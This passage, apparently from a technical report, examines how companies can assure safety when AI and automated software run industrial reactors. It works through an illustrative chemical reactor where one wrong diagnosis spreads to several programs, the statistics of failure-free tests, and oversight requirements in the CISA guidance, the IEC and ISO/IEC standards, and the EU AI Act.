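Even in the self-reliant class, the risk assessment covers only events that analysts have thought of, so companies may keep an operator partly to handle unforeseen events. Morrow and Hughes Green share Bainbridge's concern about operators taking over at short notice after long inactivity. They distinguish between a highly autonomous reactor whose operators may still have to handle unforeseen conditions and one whose operators can do little more than shut it down by hand.

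Operators may get little practice from real interventions. If a centre supervises ten reactors and each needs an intervention once in 20 years, the centre will have one every two years. With five crews taking turns, each crew will have one every ten years, and many operators will change jobs before then. Simulators can provide practice for known faults, but in an unforeseen event the operator must diagnose the plant without a prepared answer. The experiments on supervision described earlier suggest that this kind of diagnosis is particularly vulnerable.

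Training arrangements may add to the problem. Morrow and Hughes Green say that reactor vendors, rather than operating companies, may lead some training programmes. They also warn that small crews and divided responsibilities can weaken an organisation's knowledge of its own plant. Under a general licence, the NRC would not examine each operator, so it would have to check training quality in other ways.

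A company could limit the operator to shutting the reactor down and calling for help. This role takes little practice and prevents mistakes like cutting back the emergency water at Three Mile Island, but it also keeps the operator from fixing problems that a shutdown doesn't solve. Hours into that accident, a newly arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. He knew the plant and had a full control room. A shutdown button alone would not have let him stop the leak, because the reactor had already shut down.

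How much the operator on duty must be able to do depends largely on how fast the reactor heats up. At the reactor with 20 tonnes of graphite, the operator can call in specialists, who would have days to study the problem and travel to the site. At the small metal-cored reactor, 25 minutes is too short for that. If that reactor's safety case relies on human judgement in an emergency, the company must keep someone within reach of the controls with the practice and independent measurements needed for meaningful oversight.

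## Assuring a plant that combines these functions

Most of the programs described so far do one job, and their developers tested them only on that job. In a plant that runs several of them, one program's output becomes another's input, so a single wrong diagnosis can cause errors in all of them. The company therefore has to show that the combination stays safe when one program is wrong.

In this example, a chemical reactor releases 2,100 kilowatts of heat at full load. A pump drives 50 kilograms of cooling water a second through a jacket around the vessel, and the water warms by 10 °C on the way. Engineers limit this rise to 11 °C so that the vessel cools evenly. The contents should stay at 80 °C. An alarm with its own thermometer sounds at 90 °C. At 100 °C, a safety instrumented system with its own thermometer and valve shuts off the feed. All figures are illustrative.

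### A worn pump and a correct diagnosis

The pump wears until it delivers only 40 kilograms a second. A diagnosis program like PRO-AID checks two balances. At the pump's present speed the flow should be 50 kilograms a second, but the meter reads 40, so the pump balance fails. The water now warms by 12.5 °C, and 4.2 × 40 × 12.5 is still 2,100 kilowatts, so the heat balance holds. A faulty flow meter would have made both balances fail, so the program identifies the pump as the fault.

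Load-reduction software then lowers the load to 85 percent, a level engineers approved beforehand, and the water's temperature rise falls to 10.6 °C. The reference governor also receives the new flow figure, so when an operator later requests 95 percent, the governor stops at 88 percent, where the rise would reach 11 °C. The maintenance program estimates the risk of a breakdown and proposes a repair within five days. The operator checks the diagnosis against a pressure gauge at the pump, then approves a switch to the spare pump so that technicians can start work. The contents stay at about 80 °C, so the trip never acts.

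A worn pump can also stop without warning. It takes 42 megajoules to warm the vessel's contents by one degree, so without cooling they warm by 3 °C a minute at full load. That leaves just over three minutes between the alarm and the trip, or just under four at 85 percent load. Reducing the load may spare the pump, but it gives the operator only about 35 extra seconds, so the company should not count the operator as a protection layer against a sudden stop. It could install ordinary logic that starts the spare pump automatically.

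### The same pump and a wrong diagnosis

Now suppose the thermometer at the water outlet has drifted and reads 2.5 °C low. The program calculates a rise of 10 °C instead of 12.5. With a flow of 40, the heat balance gives 1,680 kilowatts, 420 too few, so both balances fail. The actual causes are a worn pump and the bad thermometer, but a single faulty flow meter, reading 40 when the true flow is 50, would also explain both failures. A program that assumes one fault at a time, or ranks two faults as less likely than one, picks the flow meter and replaces its correct reading with a calculated value of 50.

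| Function | What happens next | Inherits the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | the reactor stays at full load | yes |
| Reference governor | it predicts a 10 °C rise and would permit up to 110 percent load | yes |
| Maintenance program | it orders a new flow meter and leaves the pump alone | yes |
| Simulation that checks proposals | it approves them, using a flow of 50 | yes |
| Operator | accepts the diagnosis or questions it | depends on the display and the gauge |
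| Alarm at 90 °C | it sounds if the contents overheat | no |
| Trip at 100 °C | it shuts off the feed if the contents overheat | no |

At first, the reactor's temperature loop hides the mistake by sending in colder water. When the water cannot get any colder, the contents start to warm. The alarm and the trip still work, but the wrong diagnosis has disabled the functions that should have made them unnecessary.

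The pressure gauge at the pump would expose the mistake. Pressure loss in the jacket rises roughly with the square of the flow, so at 40 kilograms a second the loss is about 64 percent of normal. If the flow meter alone were wrong, the pressure would be normal. Connecting the gauge to the diagnosis program would improve the diagnosis, but the operator would then need a second gauge that the program cannot replace.

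### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of the general standard IEC 61508, asks for "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence". For this reactor, the company would need to support at least seven claims:

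| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The alarm and the trip work whatever the software does | drawings of separate sensors, logic and valves; proof tests; a test in which engineers feed the software false readings and confirm that the trip still acts |
| The software cannot leave its approved range | limits stored outside the software, and deliberate attempts to exceed them |
| The functions do not work against each other | a written order of priority; simulations with all the functions running |
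| The plant can run without the software | regular periods on conventional control; practice switches during simulated upsets |
| The models still match the plant | regular comparison with measurements that the software does not use |
| Software changes do not invalidate earlier evidence | a record of versions, repeated tests and a way back to the old version |
| Operators can catch and correct wrong decisions | unannounced simulator trials with the real displays |

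**Independent sensors and shutdown.** Separate thermometers can still fail together, for example if one technician calibrates them all against the same faulty instrument. The company could use different reference instruments and test the sensors on different days. It should also check for shared power supplies and cable routes.

Under **bounded authority**, the software may act only within a range that engineers have fixed, and a separate safety system takes over beyond it. Cetiner and Ramuhalli set five requirements for the autonomous control software of the experimental reactor they were designing. It must be classed as non-safety equipment, follow the rules on separation from safety systems, perform no safety function, not interfere with any safety system and not override operator commands. A reference governor can meet the last requirement only if the operator can bypass it. The design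 assumes that if the software fails to act in an upset, the safety system will shut the reactor down and remove the remaining heat. Once the safety system acts, interlocks keep the software from interfering.

The strongest argument against relying on this arrangement is that software can make a trip inadequate without changing it. In the example reactor, the trip stops the feed, but material already in the vessel goes on reacting. If the vessel holds three minutes' worth of unreacted feed, the contents warm by another 9 °C after the trip, even with no cooling. If a program runs the reactor cooler to gain margin, the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up. With 15 minutes' worth in the vessel, the contents would warm by 45 °C, and the vessel could burst even though the trip worked as designed. The company therefore has to list every condition that the trip's design assumes, including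 a minimum temperature in this example, and enforce each one outside the software.

The functions can conflict. When the governor first receives the corrected flow of 40, the water is already 1.5 °C over its limit. The simple governor has no permitted command in this condition, so the load reduction has to take priority until the water is back within the limit. The maintenance program might also request a pump stop just as production software raises the load for a large order. A sensible order of priority would be the trip, the operator's stop command, the load reduction, the governor, and then production and maintenance requests. A simpler rule, such as always choosing the cooler option, would be unsafe because of the unreacted feed.

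Cetiner and Ramuhalli planned their software as an optional addition, so operators could start the reactor and reach full power with conventional controls. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the alternative is manual control. For the example reactor, the company should design the switch to conventional control so that the conventional loops get the original flow reading of 40 back instead of the calculated 50, and the load drops to a level that is safe at the lower flow. A separate timer should start the switch if the software stops responding, since a failed program may not report its own failure.

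Model drift can hide slow wear from the diagnosis program. Suppose the pump loses 0.2 kilograms a second of flow every week, and the program refits its model each month to the latest readings. The flow falls by less than 1 kilogram a second between refits, so a program that reacts only to a difference of 2 kilograms a second will never detect the wear, even after the pump has lost a fifth of its flow. The program should keep comparing the pump with its condition when new. Repairs also cause drift, because a replacement pump that delivers 52 kilograms a second no longer fits a model of the old one.

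A supplier that hosts a language model may replace it even if the plant's engineers change nothing, so the company needs a contract that lets it keep a fixed version. Before adopting a new version, the company can test it on recorded plant upsets and run it alongside the old one without giving it control of the plant. Even if the two versions agree on old cases, the new one may handle unfamiliar cases less well.

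**Tested human intervention.** To credit operators with catching slow wear, the company would need to test them in simulator trials with wrong diagnoses, like the trials proposed earlier for wrong recommendations. If every diagnosis in the trials were wrong, operators who distrusted all diagnoses would score perfectly, although they would be of little use in the plant. The trials should therefore also include correct diagnoses, and the company should count needless rejections as well as missed errors.

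### What failure-free tests prove

If software fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Software that fails 18 percent of the time still has about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 15 trials. At 95 percent confidence, 15 successes therefore exclude only failure rates above about 18 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but 15 trials are too few to show it.

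| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 15 | above 18% |
| 39 | above 7.4% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

For larger numbers of trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1 percent takes 473 trials instead of 299. The company must also fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a favourable result by luck.

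The 15 trips that Alhazmi's main model prevented came from only five scenarios, each repeated with different measurement noise. If the noise rarely affects the outcome, the test is closer to five independent trials, which exclude only failure rates above 45 percent. Running each scenario 60 times would produce 300 episodes and show how sensitive the model is to noise, but it would provide little evidence about other kinds of upset. For that, the scenarios would have to be a random sample of the upsets that will occur in the plant, and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

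A similar rule applies to software in continuous use. If it runs for T years without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/T a year. Four years without model-related problems at Yokkaichi therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.75 a year, or one failure in 16 months. To show that such failures happen less than once in ten years, the owner would need 30 years without one, or three years without one at each of ten similar plants running the same software. The count starts again with each new software version unless engineers can show that the change does not matter.

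Engineers use equipment records to estimate how often an ordinary trip's hardware fails, so they don't have to wait for 299 upsets to establish its reliability. According to IEC's draft, the chance of failure from design mistakes, including software errors, cannot in general be quantified. The draft instead allows designers to treat the reliability target as achieved if they have met all the requirements for specification, design, testing and maintenance. Standards bodies are still writing those requirements for learned software.

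### The December 2025 guidance

Official advice on AI in industrial control is recent. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The partners come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

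CISA distinguishes software that only gives advice from software that controls equipment. A company can put each recommendation from advisory software, such as the example reactor's maintenance program, through its existing procedure for approving changes. The load reduction and possibly the governor are in the second group, for which the agencies advise caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, and using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger a human decision.

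At the example reactor, the software could stop and ask an operator before replacing a sensor reading. The operator would then have seen the wrong diagnosis before it reached the other programs. This would not help with a sudden pump stop, since three minutes is too short for a human decision.

Several other recommendations bear directly on the safety case:

- **Failsafes.** Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The company should set performance and safety thresholds for that return, and add the new ways in which the AI can fail to its safety procedures.
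- **Checks by staff.** Operators should learn to verify the software's output with other sensors or their own senses, and keep the skills they need to run the plant without it.
- **Testing.** New software should first run on test equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only afterwards in production.
- **Suppliers.** Contracts should let the operating company disable AI features, and suppliers should disclose signs that their software can give bad advice or take a wrong action.
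- **Network access.** Plants should preferably send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network.

The last point suits diagnosis and maintenance programs, which need only readings. A governor has to send setpoints back, so it would normally run inside the control network.

The agencies' strongest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI can invent plausible but false information. They do not define a safety decision. If the term covers only the work of a protection layer, a language model with bounded authority already complies, provided the trip system beneath it is left untouched. If the term also covers the decision to keep a reactor running with a worn pump, such a model would be allowed to do much less.

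The example reactor shows that a trip does not make every decision above it harmless. A language model that declared the flow meter faulty, or let unreacted feed build up, would create danger without touching the safety system. This counts against the narrow reading, which supporters of bounded authority can defend as sufficient because people make mistakes in these decisions too, the trip limits the damage from any of them, and in Alhazmi's simulation language models prevented most of the trips that ordinary control would have allowed.

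The broader reading is safer for now. A language model could still search the manuals, suggest causes and propose actions. It could perhaps also reduce the feed within fixed limits, if engineers have shown that any such reduction is safe. Decisions to keep running outside normal conditions, replace a sensor reading or postpone a test should remain with people or conventional logic, because a mistake in any of these removes protection and may go unnoticed.

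### Standards for AI in or near safety functions

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and was not written with machine learning in mind. In technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC (2024), the two main international standards bodies, acknowledge that mature safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The report describes risks and possible methods but sets no binding requirements. It classifies AI by its role, from A to D. Applied to the example reactor, the levels would look roughly like this:

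| Role of the AI | Usage level |
|---|---|
| decides when to trip the reactor | A1 |
| checks the trip's own equipment for faults but takes no decision | A2 |
| helps engineers develop the trip's logic | B1 or B2 |
| reduces load, enforces limits or plans maintenance, and so changes how often the plant needs the trip | C |
| writes energy reports and cannot affect the trip | D |

Most of the software discussed so far belongs at level C. It is easy to mistake for level D because software at both levels leaves the safety system alone. But at level D, a company has to show, through separation and control of the software's behaviour, that the software has no effect on safety.

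ISO/IEC also sort the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods can establish the required properties. A diagnosis program based on simple physical balances might qualify as class I. Deep-learning models are more likely to be class II or III, and a general-purpose language model would probably be class III today.

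The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. It applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no route for class III, so a company could not use this edition to justify a class III program as part of a trip, although it could still rate the hardware that runs the program. The draft allows a person to be part of a safety system but does not cover human factors in detail, so the evidence about operators has to come from elsewhere.

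The third edition of IEC 61508 was close to publication in late 2026. IEC lists the second part, on hardware, as still in development after a vote that closed on 13 November. That part adds requirements for diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

TS 22440 is at an earlier stage of development. Its three parts will contain requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, shows that the requirements will cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as in the example reactor. Comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the specification is published, a company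 that wants to use class II software inside a safety function has no agreed requirements to meet.

CISA recommends continually updating models with new plant data, while ISO/IEC warn that continuous learning undermines earlier verification because the software moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Continuous learning can also fit the model to common conditions at the expense of rare, critical ones. A company can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the model fixed while it runs the plant and releasing each update as a new version with its own tests.

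### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. To the extent appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
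- interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles cover three of the conditions for meaningful oversight (information, skill and authority), but not time. A regulator could reasonably hold that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" with only ten seconds to veto an action, but neither article sets a minimum.

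The duty covers only some dangerous plants. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power station or a plant that feeds the public gas network could therefore qualify, but a refinery or a plastics plant does not fit the list merely because it is hazardous. Nuclear power stations are a less clear case, because electricity supply is on the list but nuclear safety also has its own European law. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. Some chemical plants may come under the Act that way.

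Whether the Act requires human oversight of a plant's software depends largely on whether the software counts as a safety component. The definition includes components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. Software that decides when to trip the reactor clearly qualifies. The owner of a reference governor could argue that its failure endangers nobody because a separate trip protects the plant. If regulators accepted that argument, good independent protection would exempt software from the legal duty of oversight even when that software can make a trip necessary.

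The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly, so a plant that installs such software now could run it for years without a legal duty to meet Article 14.
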